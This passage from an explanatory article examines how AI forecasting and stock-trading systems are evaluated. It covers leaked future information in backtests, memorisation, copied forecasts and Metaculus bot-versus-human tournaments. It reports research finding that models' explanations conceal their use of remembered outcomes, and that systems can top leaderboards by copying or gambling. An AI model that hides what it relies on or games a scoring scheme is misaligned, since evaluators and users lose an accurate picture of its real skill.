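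They also measured how well a question's wording alone predicts its outcome. They trained a small language model from 2021, which predates all the outcomes, on earlier questions from each source and tested it on later ones. It was right more than 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions written from news articles, where guessing would be right half the time, but only 55% of the time on Metaculus questions and 59% on Manifold questions. The wording of questions that people wrote before the event gives much less information about the outcome, though apparently still some.

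Tests built from later news articles also contain too few failures. Someone in 2024 might have asked about a company's revenue for late 2025. If the company closed in early 2025, journalists stopped writing about it, and no question about that revenue would appear in the test. Studies of investment funds have the same problem when they omit funds that closed.

### Search results from the future

A forecasting system needs recent news, so a backtest has to show it the web as it was before the question was resolved. Most researchers rely on a search engine's date filter, which often fails. Publishers update pages without changing the publication date, and old articles can appear next to new headlines or comments. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to those dated between January and September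 of that year. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize.

The critic who looked into the Center for AI Safety's code had found a similar case at his first attempt. Phan and colleagues' main example was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. He searched for "Israel attack on Iran" with a cutoff of 1 October 2023, and the top result was dated 2022 but included updates from 19 April 2024.

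Leaks are harder to spot when every page is old, because the search engine still ranks pages using information about what later turned out to matter. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to before 2020, they got pages about American politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the riot at the US Capitol in 2021. Results for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute. A control search for "June 18" returned ordinary results about the date.

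In a backtest, ranking search results by links favors articles that turned out to be right. If Israel did attack Iran, people will have linked more often to the older articles that predicted an attack, so a system that reads the top ten results will see an unusually strong case for one.

Deleting pages that mention later events does not fully solve the problem. Suppose an article from March argued that a merger would fail, and its publisher added a note in June that the merger had gone through. A filter will discard the whole article, including the mistaken argument that might have misled a forecaster in March. The remaining articles will be more accurate than the ones people had at the time.

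### What the model already knows

A language model may also have learned the outcome in training, even if the question was resolved after the model's published knowledge cutoff. Companies publish cutoffs to warn users that answers about later events may be unreliable, and do not promise that the model has no information from after that date. The cutoff may cover only the main body of training text, while material added later, such as users' ratings of answers, can contain newer facts.

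Phan and colleagues relied on GPT-4o's stated cutoff of October 2023. According to Halawi, the model knew that Mike Johnson had replaced Kevin McCarthy as speaker of the US House of Representatives at the end of that month, which was the subject of one of the Metaculus questions. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024) reports that the model also seemed to know about an earthquake in November. Paleka and colleagues found that a version of the model denied knowing about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November, but gave the correct date once they told it its cutoff was a month later. They could not rule out a lucky guess, because newspapers had already discussed the November visit in October.

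A safer rule is to use only questions that resolved after the model's release, since the model cannot have trained on later text. Even then, the model's developer may add new facts to the instructions the model reads before every conversation. Anthropic's instructions for one model with a November 2024 cutoff reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump had been inaugurated in January 2025.

Training a system to forecast creates another leak. If its developers train it on who won an election and then ask who will win the primary that chose the winning candidate, the first answer reveals the second. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but then the system trains only on events soon after the ones it has just learned about, and may not learn to forecast further ahead.

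### Telling a model to forget

The training data of new models covers almost everything that has already happened, so some researchers tell a model to ignore whatever it learned after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works by giving nine models 477 questions from Metaculus tournaments and telling them to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. Of the questions, 201 had resolved before any of the models' training cutoffs, so the answers might have been in every model's training data. The other 276 had resolved after all the cutoffs.

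Without the instruction, the models were much more accurate on the older questions. The instruction removed 48% of that advantage overall, 91% on business questions, and only 33% on politics and geopolitics. It is presumably less effective at suppressing what models learned about events that thousands of articles described.

The older questions might have been easier, so the researchers compared two models on the same questions from the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions that neither model could have seen, DeepSeek was slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 against 0.21), so its lead on the 2024 questions came from memory rather than skill.

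Publishing a model's explanations from a backtest does not show that it forecast without remembering the answers, because a model can use what it remembers without mentioning it. Li, Wang and colleagues found that over 98% of explanations avoided mentioning later events, yet the forecasts still benefited from knowledge of those events. Models trained to reason at length were the best at avoiding later events in their explanations, but they also had the larger unexplained advantage on old questions, 0.097 in Brier score against 0.067 for the others.

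Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, looked for the same effect by testing 15 models on 208 Manifold questions without web search. Every model with enough questions on both sides of its cutoff was more accurate on questions resolved before it, by 5 to 26 percentage points. Memory also distorted the rankings. On all 208 questions, the average forecast of the small models that run on a personal computer had a Brier score 36% higher (worse) than that of the large commercial models. On the 94 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff, the difference was 9%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth on those questions, though 94 are too few to rank 15 models reliably.

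Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, found much less effect from memory. They asked six models about 3,000 resolved Polymarket contracts, half from before 2025 and half from after June 2025. The four Claude models scored between 0.196 and 0.220 on the earlier contracts and between 0.183 and 0.192 on the later ones, so they did slightly better on events they were less likely to have seen. Part of the reason is that the later contracts were easier. A forecaster who always gave the rate of "yes" outcomes would have scored about 0.233 on the earlier set and 0.216 on the later one.

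About 40% of the contracts in the later set had already resolved by January 2026, the cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 still did no better on that set than Sonnet 4.5, whose training data ended six months earlier. This suggests the models retain little from training about a typical Polymarket contract, which may concern a minor football match or the price of a cryptocurrency on a given day.

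Memory did affect scores on the busiest contracts. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.026 better on heavily traded contracts than on quiet ones in the earlier set, and 0.019 worse in the later set. This fits the finding that models have the most trouble ignoring what they remember about politics. Memory probably distorts backtests on elections and wars, which attract the most attention, but may have little effect on backtests of minor events.

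### Copied forecasts and bold guesses

A system can match human forecasters by copying them. On Manifold, people began betting in May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explained their reasons. A language model may have read the market's page in training, or its search tool may find it. If the model then repeats the market's probability and a researcher reports that it is as accurate as the market, the comparison is circular.

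An honest forecaster could have looked at an old price too, so copying one is not cheating in the way that learning the outcome is. But because a system can copy an existing forecast, a tie with a crowd or a market shows very little. Paleka and colleagues recommend openly giving every system the human forecast and measuring how much the system improves on it. When that forecast is a market price, this directly tests semi-strong efficiency.

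A system can also top a leaderboard by gambling. Suppose researchers run a backtest as of September 2024, with 300 questions about American policy in 2025. Assume the election is a toss-up, and each event has a two-thirds chance of happening if the Republicans win and a one-third chance if the Democrats win. The honest forecast for every question is 50%, which earns a Brier score of 0.25.

A system that assumes a Republican victory answers 67% to every question. It scores 0.222 if the Republicans win, beating the honest forecaster, and 0.333 if they lose. Its average score of 0.278 is worse than the honest forecaster's, but when many systems take part, some will have guessed the election correctly, and one of those will probably come first. Human forecasters do this too, and the winner of a 2022 contest admitted that he had chosen his answers to maximize his chance of winning instead of the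 accuracy of each one.

The same gamble can look like a trading edge. If all 300 contracts cost 50 cents, a system that guessed the election correctly buys them all and gains an average of about 17 cents on each, so its developer can show a steady profit over 300 trades. A developer whose system guessed wrong and lost an average of about 17 cents on each is less likely to publish. The 300 trades are one bet on the election, and an efficient market would have offered the same odds.

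Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current language models gamble in this way, since their answers are often inconsistent with one another. But a backtest can reward a lucky bet even if no model gambles deliberately. If a developer tries several models that lean in different political directions, the one that happened to lean towards the actual winner will look best. Testing over several separate periods, each with its own starting date, reveals this kind of luck, because a system is unlikely to guess every election, war and recession correctly.

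### Why a leak says nothing about efficiency

Even the strong form of the efficient market hypothesis requires only that Monday's price reflect what someone knew on Monday. If Thursday's news leaks into a forecast that researchers compare with Monday's price, the forecast would beat a perfectly efficient market, so the result cannot be evidence against any version of the hypothesis.

Even a very small leak of answers can make a system appear to beat the market. Suppose the market price has an average Brier score of 0.20. A system that copies the price on 95% of the questions and gives the leaked answer on the other 5% will score 0.19. Without leaks, a system would need a real edge of 10 percentage points on every question to improve as much. The gap between DeepSeek and GPT-5.1 on the same questions, 0.068, is nearly seven times that gain.

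Leaked answers nearly always improve a system's score, so a bad backtest result is more informative than a good one. If a system might have seen some of the answers and still forecasts less accurately than the market price, it probably has no edge over the market. This doesn't follow if the researchers compared its forecasts with a price from a later date.

Comparing a forecast with a market price from a different day can make a system look better or worse than it is. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents on Monday and 80 cents on Thursday, after some news, and the event then happens. A system that forecasts 78% on Thursday seems to have an 18-point edge if researchers compare it with Monday's price, though it only read the news. A system that forecasts 65% on Monday looks much worse than Thursday's price, though it was closer to the outcome than Monday's price was.

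FutureSearch found the first error in a 2024 paper, *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting*. The paper compared Manifold prices from 15 April 2024, for questions that would resolve within two weeks, with forecasts its system made at some later date. It relied on Google's date filter to keep out the news in between.

Douven corrected for the opposite error. Manifold's last prices before the questions resolved had a Brier score of 0.098, but they reflected months of news from after the models' cutoffs. He therefore looked up the price of each contract on the date of each model's cutoff. The table shows four of the 15 models.

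| Model | Cutoff | Questions resolved before the cutoff | Model's Brier score | Brier score of the price at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | 156 of 208 | 0.273 | 0.132 |
| Gemini Flash | January 2025 | 92 of 208 | 0.286 | 0.142 |
| GPT-5.4 | September 2024 | 27 of 208 | 0.347 | 0.204 |
| Mistral 7B | March 2023 | 0 of 208 | 0.413 | 0.230 |

The market's Brier score on the same questions changes from 0.098 to 0.230 depending only on which date's price is used. A system with a score of 0.15 would be much less accurate than the final price and much more accurate than the September 2024 price. Even with matched dates, every model in the study was less accurate than the market, with Brier scores 1.6 to 2.6 times as high.

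The dates match less well than they seem to. For a question that resolved before a model's cutoff, the latest price on or before the cutoff is the last price before the market closed. Three quarters of the questions put to Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved before its cutoff. On those questions, traders had late news, and the model may have remembered the outcome. The comparison is cleaner for GPT-5.4, because 181 of its questions resolved after its cutoff. But some contracts had not traded by September 2024, and for those Douven used the opening price, which can reflect later information. Leaving these contracts out did not change the result.

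The models also did worse than someone who answers 50% to every question. They could not search the web and had only a few hundred words in which to think, so the study is little evidence about systems that read the news for every question. Schoenegger and colleagues found a tie where Douven found a large gap. Douven thinks the results differ because they compared models with volunteers who each made a forecast at one moment, while he used a market in which traders keep reacting to news and to one another. His evidence suggests that the market is much harder to match.

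### Frozen collections of the web

Researchers can prevent some leaks by saving the relevant articles and the market price on the day a question opens. Months later, they can give any system the saved articles and compare its forecast with the saved price. Publishers' later edits don't affect the saved articles, and several systems can be tested on the same evidence. Paleka and colleagues suggest keeping such an index of reliable pages for each period. An easier option is to search only Wikipedia and news sites with trustworthy dates.

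Even old pages can leak the outcome of a question if a modern search engine chooses among them. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in the LessWrong discussion of the Center for AI Safety's bot that even unedited snapshots would favor articles that turned out to be right, because mistaken ones drop down the rankings or disappear. Researchers can avoid this by ranking pages with a simple count of matching words, or with a search model trained before the events. Both methods find less useful material than a modern search engine, so the system's forecasts will probably be worse than in live use.

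A frozen collection does not remove what the model itself remembers from training. One reader of FutureSearch's post proposed training a large model only on text from before 2014 and having it forecast the following decade. FutureSearch replied that it would try something similar if it had the money, but that a model trained on the results would partly learn better judgment and partly learn what happened in those years.

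Without such a model, a clean backtest can use only questions that resolved after the model's release, and that period is short for any new model. If researchers save 60 independent questions a month, they need more than five months to collect the 336 needed to show a 10-point edge in the Brier score. By then the companies will probably have released a newer model, and the researchers will have to start collecting questions again to test it.

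## Backtests on stock returns

Stocks help with the shortage of questions because several thousand American companies trade every day. Three months after a model's release, a researcher has a couple of hundred thousand daily returns to test it on. Those returns contain much less independent evidence than their number suggests, because most stocks rise and fall together.

Stocks are also the hardest prices to beat. A large company's shares can change hands for billions of dollars in a day, while the median event market that Asterisk counted had attracted $82,000 in total. At that scale, an edge of a few hundredths of a percent is worth a lot of money, and hedge funds employ large teams to find one. Their software was scoring news headlines long before ChatGPT existed. A share also never settles at a fixed value on a fixed date, so researchers have to judge a forecast by the return it would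 have earned. A strategy can earn a high return simply by taking more risk.

### Taking the market out of a 25% return

The simplest adjustment for risk is the capital asset pricing model:

portfolio return − safe return = α + β × (market return − safe return) + noise.

Here β (beta) measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market, and α (alpha) is the average return that the market does not explain. Suppose an AI-run portfolio earns 25% in a year when the market earns 20% and government bills pay 4%, and that it typically moves 1.2% for every 1% move in the market. Borrowing a little to buy more of an index fund would have given an investor the same exposure and a return of 4 + 1.2 × 16 = 23.2%, so the portfolio's alpha is 25 − 23.2 = 1.8 percentage points.

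An alpha of 1.8 points a year is also very hard to distinguish from luck. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 points a year, that alpha takes 4 × 10² ÷ 1.8², or about 123 years, to reach two standard errors. A true alpha of 25 points would take about eight months. Many studies also calculate a four-factor alpha, which usually removes the returns that come from holding small companies, cheap companies and recent winners as well.

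### ChatGPT reads the headlines

The best-known test of a language model on stocks is Lopez-Lira and Tang's *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023). Its October 2025 version uses 159,137 headlines about 4,123 American companies from October 2021 to May 2024, all published after the training data for their version of GPT-4 ended in September 2021. For each headline, they asked GPT-4 whether the news was good or bad for the company's share price in the short term, and scored the answer 1 for good, −1 for bad, and 0 if the model was unsure.

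A December 2023 headline reported that the insurer Cigna had called off its pursuit of a rival, Humana, and planned a big stock buyback. A commercial news-scoring service rated this as good news for Humana, but GPT-4 rated it as bad because Humana's shareholders had lost the premium a buyer would have paid.

For news that broke overnight, a portfolio that held the stocks whose news GPT-4 rated good and bet against those whose news it rated bad would have gained between the market's close and its next opening on 93.3% of days. Nobody could have earned those gains, because prices had already moved by the time the market opened. The result shows that GPT-4 interprets news much as traders do.

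To test market efficiency, Lopez-Lira and Tang simulated buying stocks with good news at the opening price, shorting those with bad news, and closing every position at the end of the day. The strategy gained on 58% of days and earned an average of 34 basis points a day (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point), 26 of them from shorting bad news and 8 from buying good news. Older and smaller models such as GPT-2 had negative risk-adjusted returns on the same task, so the gain seems to depend on understanding the headlines.

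This tests the semi-strong form, because anyone could have read the headlines before the market opened. It also largely avoids the joint hypothesis problem, because the strategy holds its positions for less than a day and buys some stocks while shorting others, so little of its return depends on the market. Adjusting for five standard risk factors barely changed the result.

Before trading costs, the strategy's cumulative return was about 700%. If buying and later selling a stock costs 5 basis points in total, the return falls to just over 300%, and at 10 basis points it falls to just over 100%. At 20 basis points, the strategy loses money. Costs matter this much because the strategy replaces almost its whole portfolio every day, with a daily turnover of about 190%. A cost of 10 basis points therefore takes about 19 of the 34 basis points the strategy earns per day, and it breaks even at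 a cost of about 18. Replacing only a quarter of the portfolio each day cut turnover to 46% but barely improved the risk-adjusted return after costs, because the signal fades within a day or two.

The errors are also largest where trading is most expensive. A move from a neutral to a positive score predicted an extra 9 basis points of return the next day for most companies and 49 for the smallest. Prices adjusted at once to earnings reports and clinical trial results, leaving no significant drift in the direction GPT-4 predicted. They adjusted more slowly to insiders' share transactions and companies' appearances at healthcare conferences, where the drift was 26 and 34 basis points respectively. This fits Grossman and Stiglitz's theory, which predicts that errors survive where correcting them costs most. The study is therefore good evidence against the strict version of semi-strong efficiency,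 but weak evidence against Jensen's version, which counts only profits after costs, because only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could have kept the profit.

The strategy's Sharpe ratio before costs fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang see this as suggestive evidence that traders were adopting language models and making prices more efficient. Adoption cannot explain much of the first drop, because OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022. Some of the decline may be chance, since a Sharpe ratio measured over a single quarter has a standard error of about 2.

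Leakage is another possible reason for the strong early results. OpenAI released this version of GPT-4 in March 2023, after more than half of the sample period had passed, and a model's stated cutoff doesn't guarantee that it saw no later data. However, Lopez-Lira and Tang found that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 in the later part of the sample, where leaked knowledge is least likely, which is some evidence against leakage.

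Lopez-Lira and Tang's estimates became less favorable as their sample grew. In an April 2024 version of their paper, with data ending in December 2022, they reported a 50% cumulative gain even at a cost of 25 basis points per trade. Lopez-Lira said in an interview with i3 Invest (*Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage*) that the basic form of the strategy had probably already stopped working.

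### What the models remember about markets

Many other studies test language models on years that their training data covers. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) measured how much GPT-4o has memorized about those years. When given a date and asked for that day's closing level of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, GPT-4o was off by an average of 0.61% for dates from 1990 to September 2023. For later dates, after its training data ended, it was off by an average of 16.87%. When shown about nine undated front-page headlines from one day's *Wall Street Journal*, it named the right month and year 90% of the time for days before the cutoff and 21% of the time for days after.

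A model can infer the date from a headline and may recall from its training data what the market did next. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu argue that no backtest inside the training period can separate skill from memory. Suppose a model reads a bank's report from early 2008 and forecasts that the bank's shares will collapse. The forecast could come from excellent analysis or from memory of the crash, and the backtest cannot show which. A bad forecast is also ambiguous, because the model may be imitating someone who doesn't know the outcome.

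Telling a model to ignore later information does not solve the problem. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and to say whether economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time before 2010 and 98.0% of the time between 2010 and its real training cutoff. After the cutoff it was right only 40% of the time, though this covers just six quarters. The instruction removed none of the advantage from memory, whereas Li, Wang and colleagues had found that a similar instruction removed about half of it on forecasting-site questions.

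Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether models make forecasts that require knowledge of later events. They gave a model transcripts of earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked which risks each company would face in 2020. The term "COVID-19", which did not exist yet, appeared in 6.8% of the answers. They also asked a model to pick the winners of close US House races from the candidates' biographies. It was right 70–80% of the time in races with margins of 0.5 to 2 points, which are close to coin tosses beforehand.

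Hiding the company's name does not reliably help either. Sarkar and Vafa found that a model could still name 70% of the companies from passages of their earnings calls. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu removed the names, dates, places and numbers from a call by Ethan Allen, a furniture company, and GPT-4o still identified the company, the quarter and the year.

Memorizing even a small share of past stock moves can make a model's backtest look profitable. Suppose a share typically moves 2% on the day after a headline. A model that has memorized the direction for one headline in ten, and guesses the rest at random, earns an average of 20 basis points a day on each position. Lopez-Lira and Tang's strategy earned 8 basis points a day on the stocks it bought and 26 on the stocks it shorted.

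*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a test for this kind of memory. The researcher gives the model only a company's name and a date, and asks whether the share price went up or down that day. With no news in the prompt, the model should answer that the direction is unknown. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026), a set of slides on the method, gives the example of the camera company Kodak on 29 July 2020, where the model assigns "up" a probability of about 0.9999. The researcher can also check whether a model's stock forecasts are most accurate where its recall is strongest. The measure of recall is well above zero for dates in the training period and falls to almost zero afterwards.

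Language models can predict returns from headlines to some extent even without having memorized what happened next. The *DatedGPT* models were each trained only on text up to a particular year. *DatedGPT* (2026) reports a test on 61,290 stock headlines from 2014 to 2024, each scored by a model whose training text ended before the headline appeared. When a headline's score was one standard deviation higher, the next day's return was 28.3 basis points higher on average. The figure for Llama-3.2-3B, an ordinary model more than twice the size, was 29.5. Dated models are still tiny by commercial standards. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* describes a newer series, with a separate model for each month from 2013 to 2024, whose largest members have 4 billion parameters. Unofficial estimates put GPT-4 at more than 400 times that size.

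Training on future data can even make forecasts worse. In *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models that forecast returns from past returns alone. For each date, they compared a model trained on data up to the previous year with models also trained on later data. The models with later data had larger errors in 18 of 20 comparisons on the American market, but the effect was much more mixed when models were trained on returns from around the world. Later data probably hurt because these models learn general patterns instead of facts, and patterns from 2015 may be a poor guide to 2010. A language model can learn that Kodak's shares rose on a particular day, so the result gives little reassurance about backtests of language models.

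### Longer periods and more stocks

Most published trading systems built on language models were tested briefly on a few famous stocks. FinMem was tested for six months on five stocks, and TradingAgents for three months on three. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) re-tested FinMem and a similar system, FinAgent, on far more data.

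For the original test period, October 2022 to April 2023, FinMem's developers reported a gain of 61.8% on Tesla. Re-running the system over the same period with two newer OpenAI models gave gains of 19.9% and 5.3%, still far better than holding Tesla, which lost 20.5%. On Microsoft, the reported gain was 23.3%, but one re-run lost 7.1% and the other gained 12.8%, while holding the stock would have earned 21.2%.

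Li, Kim and colleagues then ran the systems over 2004–2024 on companies drawn from the S&P 500 as it stood at the start of each test window, including companies that later failed. The table shows two ways of choosing the stocks. ARIMA is a decades-old statistical method that forecasts a price from its past values.

| Strategy | Random stocks: yearly return | Sharpe ratio | Recent winners: yearly return | Sharpe ratio |
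|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 0.32 | 9.9% | 0.38 |
| ARIMA | 6.9% | 0.26 | 13.3% | 0.54 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 | 14.0% | 0.10 |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 | 3.6% | 0.03 |

FinAgent had the highest return in the table, 14.0%. Its beta was 0.76, and its alpha after adjusting for market exposure was 6.6%. A strategy with no skill would produce an alpha at least that far from zero about a third of the time (p = 0.345), so the result is not evidence of skill. FinMem's alpha was negative. Both systems held too little stock when the market rose and too much when it fell.

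The models had probably read about most of those twenty years, but even with that advantage they did worse than a buy-and-hold investor. The result covers only two systems, which used older models and traded each stock separately instead of building a portfolio.

Later tests with better controls agree. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) simulated trading by language models during a rise, a slow decline and a crash in the American market. The simulation showed the models each headline only after the minute it was published, filled their orders at the next opening price and included trading costs. No alpha was statistically significant after adjustment for four risk factors. The five models that made more than a handful of trades all favored the stocks with the best news, but the rank correlation between a stock's news score and its return over the next five days, measured against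 an index fund, was 0.004, which is practically zero. This is consistent with Lopez-Lira and Tang, whose effect lasted a day or two, but it suggests that agents that buy on good news and hold will have missed that effect.

*From Knowing to Doing* (2026) tested ten models on Chinese stocks with the companies' identities hidden. Most of their returns came from market-wide moves and broad investing styles. The return from stock picking was close to zero for one model and negative for the other nine. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, a critical review from November 2026, cites a reproduction of TradingAgents on five stocks over one year, in which the Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after. With only one year of data, either figure could easily be luck.

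At least one study found a positive result for large companies. Anic, Barbon and colleagues (2025) started from momentum, the strategy of buying recent winners, and asked ChatGPT whether the latest news about each S&P 500 stock supported a further rise. Using the answers to choose and weight the stocks gave better risk-adjusted returns than plain momentum, including after the model's cutoff and after trading costs. Such a result would count against Jensen's version of efficiency, because big companies are cheap to trade. But it improves on one well-known strategy, and the period after the cutoff can cover only a few years.

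### Published patterns and mined ones

In a 2016 paper in *The Journal of Finance*, McLean and Pontiff tested 97 published predictors of stock returns beyond the data in which researchers had found them. Returns were 26% lower in the years after the original sample ended and 58% lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff treated the 26% as the most that data mining could explain, and attributed the further fall to investors who had read the papers and traded on them.

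If the same 58% decline applied to the headline strategy, its return would fall from 34 basis points a day to about 14, and its break-even trading cost would fall from 18 basis points to about 7. Its Sharpe ratio fell somewhat more, by 67%, from 3.68 in 2022 to 1.22 in early 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang first posted their paper in April 2023, between those two periods. The timing is consistent with publication having weakened the strategy, but two noisy numbers can't establish the cause.

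By 2016, researchers had tested hundreds of predictors on the same history of American stock returns, so many would look significant by luck. To account for this data mining, Harvey, Liu and Zhu argued that year that a new predictor's estimated effect should be at least three standard errors from zero, not the customary two. Luck alone produces a result that extreme about once in 370 tries, compared with once in 22 for two standard errors.

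The number of standard errors between a strategy's average return and zero is roughly its Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years. Before costs, the headline strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 2.97 over 2.7 years, or about 4.8 standard errors, which is well above both the old threshold and the stricter one. With costs of 10 basis points, the ratio falls to 1.29, or about 2.1 standard errors, which passes only the old threshold. The evidence that GPT-4's scores predicted returns is therefore much stronger than the evidence that anyone could have profited by trading on those scores.

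The same formula limits what a clean backtest can prove. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1, which would be very good for a fund, needs nine years of returns to reach three standard errors. If a backtest uses only the two years since a model's cutoff, the strategy needs a ratio of about 2.1 to reach the same threshold.

Even a threshold of three standard errors may be too lenient when software searches for strategies. If a language model proposes 1,000 unrelated strategies and none has any edge, the best of them will typically look about 3.2 standard errors better than zero. The model may also have read which patterns worked in the past and present them as new discoveries. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) proposes that such a system should log every strategy it tries, so that each reported result is corrected for the number tried. It also cites an audit of thirty studies of language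 models in trading, which found that researchers describe their systems' design more consistently than the assumptions behind their simulated trades.

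## Live tournaments against human forecasters

Forecasting contests avoid most leakage by asking about events that have not happened yet, whose outcomes can't appear in a model's training data or search results. Because organisers must wait for the answers, they mostly choose questions that resolve within a few months. Their contests therefore provide little evidence about forecasts for 2040.

Live tournaments still have smaller distortions. Bots may copy human forecasts or benefit from fresher news, and organisers discard some questions, as Metaculus did with 30 of the 327 in its spring 2026 bot tournament.

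In these tournaments, AI systems compete against people rather than market prices, so a bot could beat every person without contradicting the efficient market hypothesis.

### Metaculus' Pros against the bots

Metaculus first matched bots against its Pro forecasters in the third quarter of 2024. In spring 2026, it put 297 scored questions to 173 bots and gave 99 of those questions, chosen at random, to ten Pros as well. The questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March.

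The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, which Metaculus hid from the bots. The bots forecast in the last 90 minutes of those three days, so they had the latest news, while a Pro had it only if she came back to update.

Metaculus then combined the ten Pros into one team and ten of the best bots into another. On a yes-or-no question, a team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The bot team's head-to-head score on that question is

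100 × ln(bot team's probability for what happened ÷ Pro team's probability for what happened).

If the Pros gave 60% to the outcome that occurred and the bots gave 50%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.50 ÷ 0.60), or about −18. Zero is a tie, and a positive score means the bots did better. The table shows the bots' average score per question for each season. The last column converts that average into the probability the bots would have given the correct outcome if the Pros had given it 60%.

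| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Bots' forecast if the Pros gave 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 53.6% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 54.9% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 50.3% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 59.8% |

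For summer, Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935, which implies the interval in the table. If the two teams were equally good, a gap of at least 0.26 would appear in about 93 seasons out of 100. The improvement from spring to summer could also easily be luck (p = 0.784). The improvement from mid-2025 to spring 2026 probably isn't, because it is about 19 points, four times its standard error.

Better models account for some of that jump. Metaculus runs its own bots with one fixed prompt and changes only the model. In spring it ran eight models both in their standard form and with more reasoning, and all eight scored higher with more reasoning. Developers' scaffolds have also improved, and the best of Metaculus' simple bots fell from 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 to 18th of 173 in spring 2026.

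### How close is a tie?

The last two seasons rule out the large gaps of 2025, but not differences that would matter a great deal to a trader. If every question were a true coin toss, the Pros answered 50%, and the bots answered either 40% or 60%, the bots would lose only about 2 points per question on average, because their error would help them half the time. Both intervals include −2 and +2, so the bots could typically be 10 percentage points further from the truth than the Pros, or 10 closer. On an exchange, a difference of that size is worth 10 cents on a $1 contract, which is a very large edge.

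The Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the spring questions, but the average scores were nearly level because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The average score is a better guide than the number of wins, which favors whichever side is more confident. For example, if a type of event happens 92% of the time, and the Pros forecast 95% while the bots forecast 90%, the Pros win 92% of the questions by 5 points each but lose the rest by 69 points each, and end up slightly behind on average.

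In spring the bots were ahead on questions with numeric answers (+3.47) and behind on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple choice (−5.02). Metaculus warns that these samples are small. If the pattern is real, it wouldn't help someone trading event contracts, which are yes-or-no questions. Some of the bots' lead on numeric questions may also come from how forecasts were entered. When the answer had to be a whole number, some developers had their bots put all the probability on whole numbers, which people entering forecasts on screen couldn't easily do. Metaculus changed the format of such questions when it found them.

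### Picking the ten best bots

If Metaculus chose the ten best of 173 bots by their scores on the questions the Pros answered, the selection would distort the comparison, because some bots would be chosen for lucky scores that also counted towards the team's result. The 95% intervals for the top ten bots in spring were about 8.5 points wide on average, so one standard error was about 2 points. Even if all 173 bots were equally good, the ten leaders would score about two standard errors, or 4 points, above their true level. That is three times the spring gap between the teams.

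Metaculus avoids this by ranking the bots only on questions that the Pros did not answer. The two sets of questions are not fully independent, because they come from the same months. A bot that guessed correctly about a war or an interest-rate cut may have gained points for it in both.

The bot team was picked using rankings from the whole season, so nobody could have assembled it in January, whereas Metaculus chose the Pros for their earlier records. The score therefore describes a combination of the bots that turned out best, and a customer who buys one system should expect a lower score. In spring the top-ranked bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

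The method of choosing the bot team has also changed. Metaculus noted at the time that the "team" in the fourth quarter of 2024 was a single bot, and the current method dates from early 2025. The first two rows of the table are therefore not fully comparable with the rest.

Individual Pros still do better than individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. In summer, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten.

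The Pros lead as individuals but only tie as a team, probably in part because they can read one another's forecasts before settling on their own. Each Pro's forecast already reflects some of the group's judgment, so taking the median adds less. The bots work alone, so combining their forecasts cancels more of their errors. Ranking by total points also penalises bots that miss questions. A bot called Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2 points in spring, a higher average than six of the Pros, but it answered only 71 of the 99 questions and finished 15th.

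### The Metaculus Cup

Anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup, the most popular tournament for people on Metaculus. Metaculus (2026) releases new topical questions each week and offers $5,000 in prizes. Bots may take part but cannot win money.

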